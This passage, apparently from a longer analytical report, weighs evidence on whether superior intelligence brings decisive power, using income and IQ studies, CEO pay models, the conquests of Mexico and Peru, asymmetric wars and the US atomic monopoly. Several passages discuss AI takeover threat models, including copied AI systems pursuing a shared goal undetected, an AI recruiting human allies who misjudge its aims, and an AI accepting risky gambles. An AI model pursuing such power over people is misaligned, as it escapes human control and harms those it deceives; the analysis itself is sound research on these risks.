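Someone using AI persuasion to escape the limits of an office would have to win over legislators, judges and officers as well as voters. These people can take their time, consult colleagues and hear the other side, and they would have to stay persuaded for years. An effect that falls from 13 points to 2 within months is a weak basis for that. The limits would be much weaker if those people all relied on the same company's AI every day, since daily advice could renew the effect as fast as it faded.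 They would be weaker still if machines replaced the officials and soldiers, because there might then be no one who could refuse an unlawful order.

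## Individual talent: income, rank and benefit to others

Almost every worker in the labour market earns something, whereas only one candidate wins an election. Researchers can compare pay with test scores for hundreds of thousands of people. Higher scores go with higher pay, but for most people the difference is modest. A few people near the top earn many times more than rivals who are almost as good. Firms that invent things keep only about 2% of the value they create.

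### What a higher test score buys

In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) compared the IQ scores of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 with their later finances. With various other factors held constant, each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, would therefore earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 a year more than a similar person with an average score of 100.

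*Smart and rich?*, a figure from a Macmillan psychology textbook, shows a correlation of 0.30 between the intelligence scores and incomes of 7,403 people. If scores and incomes followed normal distributions, the higher scorer of two random people would have about a 60% probability of also being the higher earner. Someone with a score of 130 would have about a 67% probability of earning more than someone with 100, which matches the expected score of a chess player rated roughly 125 points above their opponent.

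These figures could overstate what ability is worth, because well-off parents may raise both a child's test score and the child's later income. The participants also took the test when they were between 15 and 22, so their schooling may have affected their scores. Falch and Sandgren Massih avoided this problem by using tests of ten-year-olds in the Swedish city of Malmö in 1938, whose earnings they could follow to the age of 65. The figures could also understate what ability is worth, because a comparison between people with equal schooling leaves out whatever people earn because their ability helped them through school. In the Malmö study, most of the return to early ability came through education.

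Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that people with below-average scores were about as wealthy as higher scorers "in similar circumstances". But ability can change a person's circumstances. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that, beyond a certain point, each extra year of school went with more than $2,200 in additional net worth. If ability got someone through four more years of school, the resulting $9,000 or so would count as an effect of schooling in a comparison that held schooling constant. Divorce went with a loss of more than $28,000, so a test score can easily matter less to a person's wealth than events that have little to do with it.

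### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) reversed the usual question and asked how able people are at each level of pay. They studied about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the army's conscription test. According to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*, the men took the test at 18 or 19, and the researchers compared their results with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Ability and pay were strongly related overall. Above about €60,000 a year, however, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them.

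Such a result can occur even when high ability helps people reach the top. Suppose a town has ten brilliant people, each with a 20% chance of getting a top job, and 500 fairly able people, each with a 2% chance. On average, two brilliant people and ten fairly able ones will get top jobs, so five out of six people in those jobs will be only fairly able, even though each brilliant person was ten times as likely to get one.

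Because of luck, the most successful people can even be less skilled, on average, than the moderately successful. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes simulations by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. Extremely skilled people do well in the simulations, but they are rare, and most of the people who get an extraordinary run of luck come from the much larger group with moderate skill. Keuschnigg and his co-authors likewise suspect that luck and family background explain the Swedish plateau, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). They had no data on women or on other kinds of ability.

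Unlike the Swedish data, Finnish data show no plateau in average ability among high earners. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used Finnish army tests and earnings records similar to Sweden's, with up to 336,000 men in the strictest version of the sample. In both countries, average ability was roughly flat up to the 40th percentile of earnings and then rose. Near the 90th percentile, it stopped rising in Sweden but began rising faster in Finland. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had scored in the highest of the army's nine bands.

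Terviö could not explain the difference. Future high earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously, or the two countries may classify business owners' income differently. But a later peer-reviewed paper by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö found the same steepening in Norway as in Finland (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024). The plateau therefore looks more like a peculiarity of Sweden, or of its data, than a general limit on how much ability can raise income.

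Even so, Finnish men in the top 1% of earners averaged only about the 80th percentile on the test, so roughly one man in five scored at least as high as the average top earner. Test scores vary fairly little at the top of the pay scale, even though pay varies widely there.

### How a small lead earns a large income

The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the standard explanation in 1981 with his theory of superstars. Suppose listeners would pay up to $10.10 for a recording by the best singer and $10 for one by the second best, and extra copies cost nothing to make. If the two compete on price, the second singer cuts her price almost to zero. The best singer can still charge just under 10 cents more and sell to everyone, so the second singer earns almost nothing. With the same voice, the best singer earns about $10 in a town of 100 listeners and about $1 million in a market of ten million.

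*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) applies the same idea to chief executives. In its model, an executive with talent T adds S × C × T to the value of a company worth S, where C is a constant that measures how much talent matters. The same talent therefore adds more value at a larger company. Suppose one executive would raise a company's value by 0.2% and another by 0.1%. If the better one runs a $100 billion company and the other a $10 billion company, together they add $210 million. If they swap jobs, they add $120 million. The larger company can outbid the smaller one for the better executive, so the best executive ends up at the largest company, the second best at the second largest, and so on.

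Pay then has to keep each company from bidding for the next executive up the ranking. The difference in pay between neighbours must equal what the slightly better executive would add:

pay gap at rank n = C × (company size at rank n) × (talent gap at rank n).

The nth-largest company is worth roughly 1/n as much as the largest. Gabaix and Landier estimate that the talent gap between executives next to each other in the ranking falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). Multiplying company size by the talent gap gives a pay gap proportional to 1/n^(4/3), and adding up the pay gaps from the bottom of the ranking gives pay proportional to 1/n^(1/3). The top executive therefore earns 250^(1/3), or 6.3, times as much as the 250th.

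Median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million in 2004, and the 250th-largest company was worth $25 billion in 2003 (both in 2000 dollars). The table below is calculated from these figures and the formula. Its last two columns compare each executive with the 250th.

| Executive's rank | Value of own company | Pay | Extra value at company 250 | Extra value at own company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
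| 250 | $25 billion | $8.3 million | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | $125 billion | $14.3 million | $2.7 million | $14 million |
| 10 | $625 billion | $24.4 million | $3.7 million | $92 million |
| 1 | $6,250 billion | $52.5 million | $4.1 million | $1,016 million |

Having the country's best executive for a year at no extra cost would raise the 250th company's value by $4.1 million, or 0.016%. But the best executive earns $44 million more than the 250th, so the company has no reason to bid. The tenth-ranked executive is worth an extra $3.7 million to the 250th company and an extra $92 million to the tenth. The top row is exaggerated, since no company at the time was worth close to $6 trillion, but the pattern holds without it. Medallion's edge shrank as the fund invested more, whereas a good executive's decisions affect the whole company at once.

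The model also implies that pay can rise without any change in talent. If every large company becomes six times as valuable, each talent gap is worth six times as much and pay rises sixfold. American chief executives' pay and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, checked the model against later years. From 2007 to 2009, company values fell by 17% and pay by 28%. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

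The model fits less well before 1970. American executives' pay barely changed between 1936 and 1970, and Gabaix and Landier call for a fuller explanation of that period. They also infer talent from pay instead of measuring it. Other economists think that executives use their influence over boards to raise their own pay, in which case the true differences in talent could be smaller than 0.016%. Gabaix and Landier reply that if this explained the whole increase in pay since the early 1980s, the average American chief executive would be stealing about 80% of his pay, which they find implausible. Their model is compatible with a milder version of this explanation, in which some boards overpay and others have to match them.

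### What innovators keep

An inventor's position is almost the reverse of a star executive's, because the total benefit can be enormous but most of it goes to other people. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the benefit of technological progress American firms kept as profit between 1948 and 2001, and concluded that it was "only a minuscule fraction". The economist Don Boudreaux gives the figure as 2.2% in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), meaning that the innovator keeps $2.20 of every $100 of value an innovation creates beyond its cost. Most of the rest goes to consumers.

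Competition can produce a share that small within a few years. Suppose a firm invents a process that saves $100 million a year and keeps $10 million of the first year's savings as profit. Imitators then reduce its profit by a quarter each year. Over 20 years the process saves $2 billion, and the firm keeps about $40 million of it, or 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

Nordhaus suggests that excessive optimism may explain why firms innovate for so little. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* adds that investors in the internet boom may have overestimated how much of the new technology's value its creators could keep. The 2.2% is an average across the economy, so individual firms may keep far more or lose money. A firm that used an invention in secret, or had no competitors, might keep a larger share than one that sold it in a competitive market.

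Studies of income miss most of this benefit. Terviö cites research on Finnish conscripts in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. If the top scorers' inventions matched Nordhaus's average, their higher earnings would be a small part of what their ability produced.

### Nations, geniuses and power

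Patel uses this difference between what talented people produce and what they get to argue that people conflate intelligence with power. He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then realising that this definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate less with that skill than with height. He therefore doubts that training AI to do valuable tasks such as coding will make it correspondingly good at gaining power.

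He also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers. In his view, people in smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors, which benefits everyone around them.

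A strong correlation between countries' average scores and incomes does not establish a spillover, in which one person's intelligence raises other people's incomes. If each person's income depended partly on their own score and partly on luck, but not on anyone else's score, averaging over millions of people would remove most of the luck, just as it did over 100,000 bets. National scores and incomes could then be almost perfectly correlated even if the correlation between individuals was only 0.3. To find a spillover, we would have to know whether an extra point in the national average raises average income by more than an extra point in one person's score raises that person's income.

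The data on national IQ are also disputed. Much of the research uses figures compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Critics object that many of the figures come from small or unrepresentative samples, and that Lynn and Vanhanen estimated missing scores from those of neighbouring countries. Tests may also measure different things in countries with very different schools.

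Even with good data, prosperity could raise scores as well as result from them, since richer countries can afford better schools, nutrition and health care. Scores can change quickly. The Finnish army kept its test essentially unchanged, but the average rose from 5.05 on its nine-point scale for men born in 1962 to 5.87 shortly before the army rescaled the results in 1996, a gain of about six IQ points in roughly 15 years. Spillovers from talent are real, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests, but national IQ scores are a weak way to measure them.

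Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh all of these. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, that the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world, that elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and that IQ has a modest effect on income.

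Grace thinks humans owe their power mostly to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of many people, most of them dead. A person today who was twice as smart as anyone else could only buy more of the same technology, not technology twice as good. Modern Americans therefore differ in income while using nearly all the same tools.

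She argues that AI could beat people in a zero-sum contest without gaining any more from it than people ever did. This is true of the total prize. But if two equal rivals have each been winning half the contests and one starts winning them all, its income doubles and the other's falls to zero.

### Would AI be different?

Grace uses chess to dispute a common reply to the evidence from human lives, which is that people are too similar for us to learn much from their differences about a far more capable machine. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, and an amateur may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points above a program that plays at random, by her rough estimates. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

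Chess is good evidence that human abilities can differ widely, but the Elo scale measures only the probability of winning, not what a similar difference in ability would earn in an economy. The income studies don't show this either, because they cover only the human range of ability.

The stronger reply is that people can copy AI. A commenter under Patel's post imagines a highly capable system running as thousands of nearly identical copies, which might pursue shared goals in ways that humans could not easily prevent or even detect. Grace partly agrees. She expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating, and thinks their ability to take over depends on how much intellectual work they can do in total. They probably could take over if together they matched a million modern civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable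 than the mathematician John von Neumann.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about 100,000 people several years. Grace points out that it took this much work even with von Neumann's help. A workforce of 100,000 copies of von Neumann would have been very different, but it would still have needed uranium, factories and time for experiments.

Being able to copy an AI does not guarantee its owner a large income. If two companies offer AI lawyers of nearly equal quality, they are in the same position as the two singers. The better lawyer's owner can sell to everyone, but can charge only the cost of the computers plus what the difference in quality is worth to clients. A small difference could still bring in billions if enough clients used the service. If a rival closed the gap, that profit would disappear and the clients would get almost all the benefit.

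Copying could also change who gets the spillovers. Trevithick's ideas mostly benefited people who owed him nothing. If an AI's copies all worked towards one goal, each copy's ideas would help the others, and the group could keep gains that a human inventor would lose to strangers. Such a group would resemble Patel's nation of engineers more than his impoverished inventor, so his comparison suggests that copied AI could become much more powerful than any single genius. This assumes that the copies share a goal and can keep their ideas to themselves. Grace expects AI systems' work to be sold to many buyers, with the proceeds going to the systems' human owners, in which case the copies would gain little however much they produced.

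## War and conquest: battles won, territory gained and advantages left unused

Workers and inventors mostly gain by selling what they make, whereas armies can take land and wealth by force. But a side can win most of its battles and still lose the war, failing to get what it fought for. A side that wins the war then has to hold what it won, often for decades and against people who want it back.

Suppose an invader has a 90% chance of conquering a country, and each year afterwards a revolt has a 5% chance of driving the invader out. The invader then has about a 32% chance (0.90 × 0.95^20) of still holding the country after 20 years. The gambler's ruin model leaves out this risk because its game ends for good once one player has everything, whereas a conqueror can still lose all earlier gains in a single defeat.

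### The conquest of Mexico

In 1519 the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in what is now Mexico, much of which the Aztec Empire ruled. He had 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, or about 500 men and 13 horses according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000.

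Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented the Aztecs. His most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state and old enemy of the empire. They added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to his roughly 500 Spaniards, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. In 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors, but the people of Tenochtitlan then rose up and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses.

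Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with a much larger army, and the city fell on 13 August after an eleven-week siege. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* lists 900 to 1,300 Spanish infantry, 86 to 96 cavalry, 16 guns and 80,000 indigenous allies. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Oxford University Press's blog puts the non-Spanish share of the attackers at more than 99%. With 80,000 allies the share would be a little over 98%, so the blog's figure implies a larger allied army.

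Kokotajlo also writes that Cortés landed with a force about a thousandth the size of Tenochtitlan's. By his own figures for 1521, the ratio was between 1/160 and 1/600. Both ratios make the conquest look more surprising than it was, because the two armies were of comparable size by the time of the siege. Steel swords, guns and horses helped small groups of Spaniards break up attacks and survive until help arrived, but a thousand men could hardly have taken a city of 200,000 with these advantages alone.

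Cortés claimed the whole region as New Spain, including his allies' lands, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. Spain ruled it for three centuries. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* describes him as probably the wealthiest man in the New World, with a lordship over thousands of square miles, until the Spanish crown curtailed his power. His soldiers did worse, and New World Encyclopedia estimates that 450 to 860 Spaniards died in the siege, at least about a third of the Spanish force.

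### What smallpox did

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the force that came to arrest Cortés, and took five months to get to Tenochtitlan, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) estimate in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* that the epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people. A common estimate is that 25 million people lived in Mexico before the Spaniards came, which would mean that between a fifth and a third of them died.

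A medical review, *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, calls the outbreak the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory. Kokotajlo disagrees, pointing out in the comments under his essay that the disease arrived after the Spaniards had already seized the emperor and fled the city, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that a huge army still defended Tenochtitlan in 1521.

An epidemic that hits both sides equally barely changes the balance of numbers between them. Suppose 1,000 Spaniards and 100,000 allies face 200,000 Aztecs, and smallpox kills 30% of everyone except the Spaniards. The attackers had 50.5% as many men as the defenders before the epidemic and have 50.7% as many afterwards. Spanish immunity barely matters because there are so few Spaniards. But smallpox also killed Cuitláhuac, the new Aztec emperor, and disrupted the city shortly before it needed firm leadership, so it could have affected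 the siege more than the change in relative numbers alone would have.

Disease probably helped Spain hold Mexico more than it helped Cortés take it. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people. The high estimates for all three epidemics add up to 25 million, the whole population before the conquest, so they are probably too high unless births replaced many of the dead. Former allies who might have turned on the Spaniards lost people in each epidemic, while settlers kept arriving from Spain. Kokotajlo accepts that disease may have helped the Spaniards betray their allies and dominate the region.

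### Three conquests as precedents for takeover

Kokotajlo uses the conquest to argue that an AI could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. His second example is Francisco Pizarro, who reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro promised the emperor peace, ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months. His third is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. Afonso had no help from disease, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon.

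Kokotajlo argues that better technology can't be the whole explanation. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo suggests that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent over a century taking ports along the African coast. Since these advantages were modest, an AI might need only somewhat better military software, cyberattacks and propaganda than its opponents, and some people willing to follow its advice, rather than miraculous weapons or perfect persuasion.

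However, Kokotajlo overstates how reliably such expeditions succeeded. He says that Afonso completed his plan to control the ocean's trade by 1513, but Afonso failed to capture Aden that year and so could not close the Red Sea to rival merchants. Kokotajlo also denies that the conquistadors had many failures for each success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in 1520, marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. A fair estimate of a small force's chances has to include failed expeditions like this one.

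A more basic objection from historians is that it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, as Dyck (2024) argues in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books. In one of those books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards to pursue their own aims. The archaeologist David Carballo told *Discover* that the Tlaxcalans probably saw the newcomers as one more power that could be useful to them. They knew the Aztec kind of empire, which taxed its subjects but mostly left them alone, and they did not expect anyone to want total control.

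Kokotajlo answered this in the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom. He wrote that an AI could have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between groups of people, one of which relied on the AI for advice. He is right that the Spaniards ended up in charge despite depending on allies. But that dependence changes what the conquest is evidence for, because Cortés joined a coalition about as large as its enemy and then took most of the gains, rather than beating an army hundreds of times larger than his own. An AI could do the same only if it found powerful people who expected to gain from its victory and misjudged what it would do next.

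The Spaniards also took much longer to secure their conquests than to win the first battles. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Organised Inca resistance ended in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest of the Americas was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century.

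### Wars between unequal sides

Three famous conquests are too few to show how often the stronger side wins. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's article *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998, and the weaker side won nearly a third of them, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. His later book of the same name extends the data to 200 wars up to 2003, of which the stronger side won 71.5%. He counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

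He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. Because great powers have commitments elsewhere, he halved the stronger side's total and included a war only if that side was still at least five times as powerful. Multiplying the two numbers makes the gap look larger than it is. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy counts as about ten times as powerful, or just over five times after halving, which is enough for the war to be included.

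The stronger side's win rate fell steadily over two centuries. The win counts in this table follow from Arreguín-Toft's percentages.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 30 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 62 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 28 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 21 | 48.8% |

The last period includes only 43 wars, so the underlying win rate could plausibly be from 35% to 63%. But chance alone is very unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 49%.

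The table covers 198 wars, of which the stronger side won 141. The book's overall figure implies 143 victories in 200 wars, so Arreguín-Toft must have counted the two extra wars, in Afghanistan and Iraq, as victories for the United States and its allies. That was reasonable when the book came out in 2005, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, so whether a war counts as a victory can depend on when it is judged.

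The data probably understate how useful power is, because they include only cases where the weaker side fought. A weak state that expects to lose will often give in to a threat, and the sample leaves out these wins for the stronger side. If stronger states won 70 wars out of 100 and got their way in another 100 disputes without fighting, their success rate across all 200 would be 85%.

Andrew Mack, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that powerful states lose small wars because they have less at stake than their weaker opponents, who are fighting for survival. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this could explain why strong states lose, but says it doesn't explain why they have lost more often over time. He thinks the two sides' strategies matter more than their starting power. A strong army does well when both sides fight conventional battles, or when each tries to break the other's will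 to fight. It does badly when it seeks conventional battles against guerrillas who avoid them, because the war drags on and the public at home loses patience. On his account, guerrilla methods spread after 1945 while the great powers kept preparing for conventional war.

If Arreguín-Toft is right, the data are less reassuring about AI than they first seem, because superior resources often fail to decide a war and a good strategy can make up for a shortage of them. This favours a clever actor with few resources, much as Leela's skill made up for a missing rook. But weaker sides have usually won by making a foreign army leave, which is a far smaller achievement than conquering that army's country. Their victories are therefore poor evidence that a small actor could dominate everyone else.

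### Winning the battles in Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam to keep the south independent of the communist north. During the Tet holiday of 1968, about 80,000 communist troops attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in South Vietnam. American and South Vietnamese forces retook nearly all of them within weeks and killed tens of thousands of the attackers. But the scale of the offensive convinced many Americans that the war would not end soon. At the end of March, President Lyndon Johnson limited the bombing of the north, called for talks and announced that he would not seek re-election.

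The last American combat troops left Vietnam in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later. The American colonel Harry Summers recalled telling a North Vietnamese officer in 1975 that the North had never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. The officer answered that this might be true but was irrelevant.

His answer makes sense if each side stops fighting when its losses become unacceptable. Suppose the stronger side wins every battle, losing 100 soldiers each time while the weaker side loses 1,000. The stronger side's voters will accept 5,000 deaths and the weaker side's leaders will accept 100,000. After 50 battles the stronger side withdraws, having won them all, though its opponent could have fought another 50. In the gambler's ruin, the winner of each round adds to its holdings, but in this war both sides lose soldiers in every battle, and the result depends on which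 side can bear its losses longer.

About 58,000 Americans and more than 200,000 South Vietnamese soldiers died in the Vietnam War, while the Vietnamese government later put military deaths on the communist side at about 1.1 million. North Vietnam got what it had fought for despite these much heavier losses. The United States failed to get what it wanted, but its territory was never in danger, and it remained much the richer and stronger of the two countries.

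### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. It had far fewer than most people at the time probably imagined. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures, and the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the environmental group NRDC gives higher unofficial estimates.

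| End of year | Official figure | NRDC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

If war broke out, American planners intended to use these bombs against 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. By the official count, they had fewer than 70 bombs at the end of 1948. In May 1949 a committee of six officers finished the first systematic study of what the attack would achieve. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target and left the chance of getting through Soviet defences to a separate study.

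Even on that assumption, they concluded that the attack "would not, per se" make the Soviet Union capitulate. It would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, though not permanently, and could kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities. Most survivors would become more willing to fight, because the bombs would seem to confirm what Soviet propaganda said about foreign powers. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into selected areas of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, but they would later weaken, mainly for lack of fuel.

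The estimate of Soviet resolve was the least certain part. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff called it informed opinion on a controversial matter. But the Soviet Union had recently lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, ten times as many as the attack might kill, and had fought on after the invaders occupied much of its industry. Those losses came over four years, though, so they don't show how a government would react to millions of deaths in a month.

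Harmon and colleagues still thought the bomb extremely valuable, because it was the only way to damage the Soviet war effort quickly, and early use would help the other armed forces and save many Allied lives. In their judgement, then, atomic bombs would improve the odds of winning a war but would not win it on their own.

Americans could not be confident of dominating the world with their atomic monopoly, and many would not have wanted to start such a war even if they had been confident. NSC 68, an April 1950 policy paper for President Harry Truman, judged that an atomic attack alone would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It added that the public would probably still rally behind the war effort.

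The United States had only a handful of bombs in the first years of its nuclear monopoly, so inability better explains why it didn't exploit its advantage then. By 1949 it could have killed millions of people and severely damaged the Soviet Union, so unwillingness matters more. We can't tell how much each reason contributed, because the United States never had both a monopoly and an overwhelming arsenal. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967, according to *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), and by then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return.

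A country that is already doing well needs better odds than a struggling one to justify a gamble. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a state and a failed one leaves it with 20. If its current position is worth 80, it should attack only if the chance of success is above 75%. If its position is worth 30, a chance above 12.5% is enough. The United States after 1945 was the richest country in the world and had a great deal to lose, whereas Cortés had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and could expect arrest if he went home with nothing. A reader of Grace's summary suggested that an AI that cared little about risk and a great deal about the distant future might accept a gamble that a government would refuse.

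### Would the first AI power win its wars?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, 24 November 2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the first country to use human-level AI in war would gain less than people expect. He expects real military benefits, but ones too small to justify a secret race or an attack on a country about to develop such AI.

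One of his reasons is that opponents in war make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on the open road and 30% of the time on the guarded one, an attacker who doesn't know which is which will succeed 60% of the time, however clever it is. Better weapons that raised the two figures to 95% and 80% would increase the overall chance of success to 87.5%. A drone that showed which road was open would increase it to 90% with the original weapons. Unpredictability therefore limits the gains from better guessing much more than the gains from better reconnaissance or weapons.

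Weisiger answers that opponents would find ways to counter those gains too. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and nets. The earlier cases suggest that opponents' success depends on how much time they have. According to Dyck's review, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, but they were adapting during an invasion. Cortés won less than two and a half years after landing. The Soviet Union had four years to build its own bomb, along with large industries, good physicists and spies inside the American project. A first mover's advantage would be small against a rival like that, but could be much larger against one with no time to respond.

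Weisiger also doubts that cyberattacks could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because there is no reliable way into systems with no outside connection. Such systems can still sometimes be breached. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably entered the plant on a USB drive. Weisiger's claim that AI would not reliably disable every critical system is therefore more plausible than a claim that such systems are safe. Whether or not cyberattacks succeed, he expects a rival to keep enough nuclear weapons after any first strike to protect its most important interests.

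The American atomic monopoly supports his general conclusion. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949 even though only the United States had atomic bombs. But the American stockpile was small, growing from 13 bombs to 50 in the year the blockade began, so the case doesn't show what a country could do with a monopoly on something far more powerful that it could produce in large quantities.

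Weisiger's last reason is political. The United States easily defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the political systems it wanted, and he does not think more military capacity would have helped. He adds that people who suspected AI propaganda might resist an occupier more stubbornly. Vietnam and the falling win rate in Arreguín-Toft's data fit his argument well, but Mexico does not, because the invader got most of its army through local politics. Whether people in a conquered country help or resist seems to depend on who ruled them before and what they think the invaders want.

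AI could also weaken the political constraint on the stronger side. In the example with 50 battles, the stronger side goes home because its voters will accept only 5,000 deaths. If it sent machines instead of soldiers, it could fight all 100 battles and exhaust its opponent, as long as its factories replaced what it lost. Weisiger expects AI-run forces to lose equipment quickly, so their effectiveness would depend on the rate of resupply. A country's chance of winning such a long war would then depend more on how much its economy could produce than on how clever its AI was in battle.

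## The race between states for advanced AI: models of winning and of outgrowing rivals

Politicians and AI executives often describe the United States and China as racing to build advanced AI. The country that is ahead is more likely to get there first, but the value of getting there first depends on how much of the benefit reaches the other country and whether that country can still catch up afterwards.

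### Racing or pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use separate symbols for the chance of winning and the value of winning, so we can change one and hold the other fixed. In their model, which has not undergone peer review, two states compete to build superintelligence. Each chooses between racing and pausing to make its system safe. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

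P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the leader wins 73% of the time. If σ falls to 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time with the same advantage. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, in which a 73% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 174 rating points.

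If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W = 1, but if W = 0.7 it gets 0.3, for example because some of the new technology spills over. If the winner loses control, both states get −C, so C measures how bad losing control is relative to the value of a safe win.

The safety level s is the probability that the winner keeps control. Roussel and colleagues set it to 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. They chose the rough figure of 15% for the risk from racing partly because between 38% and 51% of AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of a comparable disaster.

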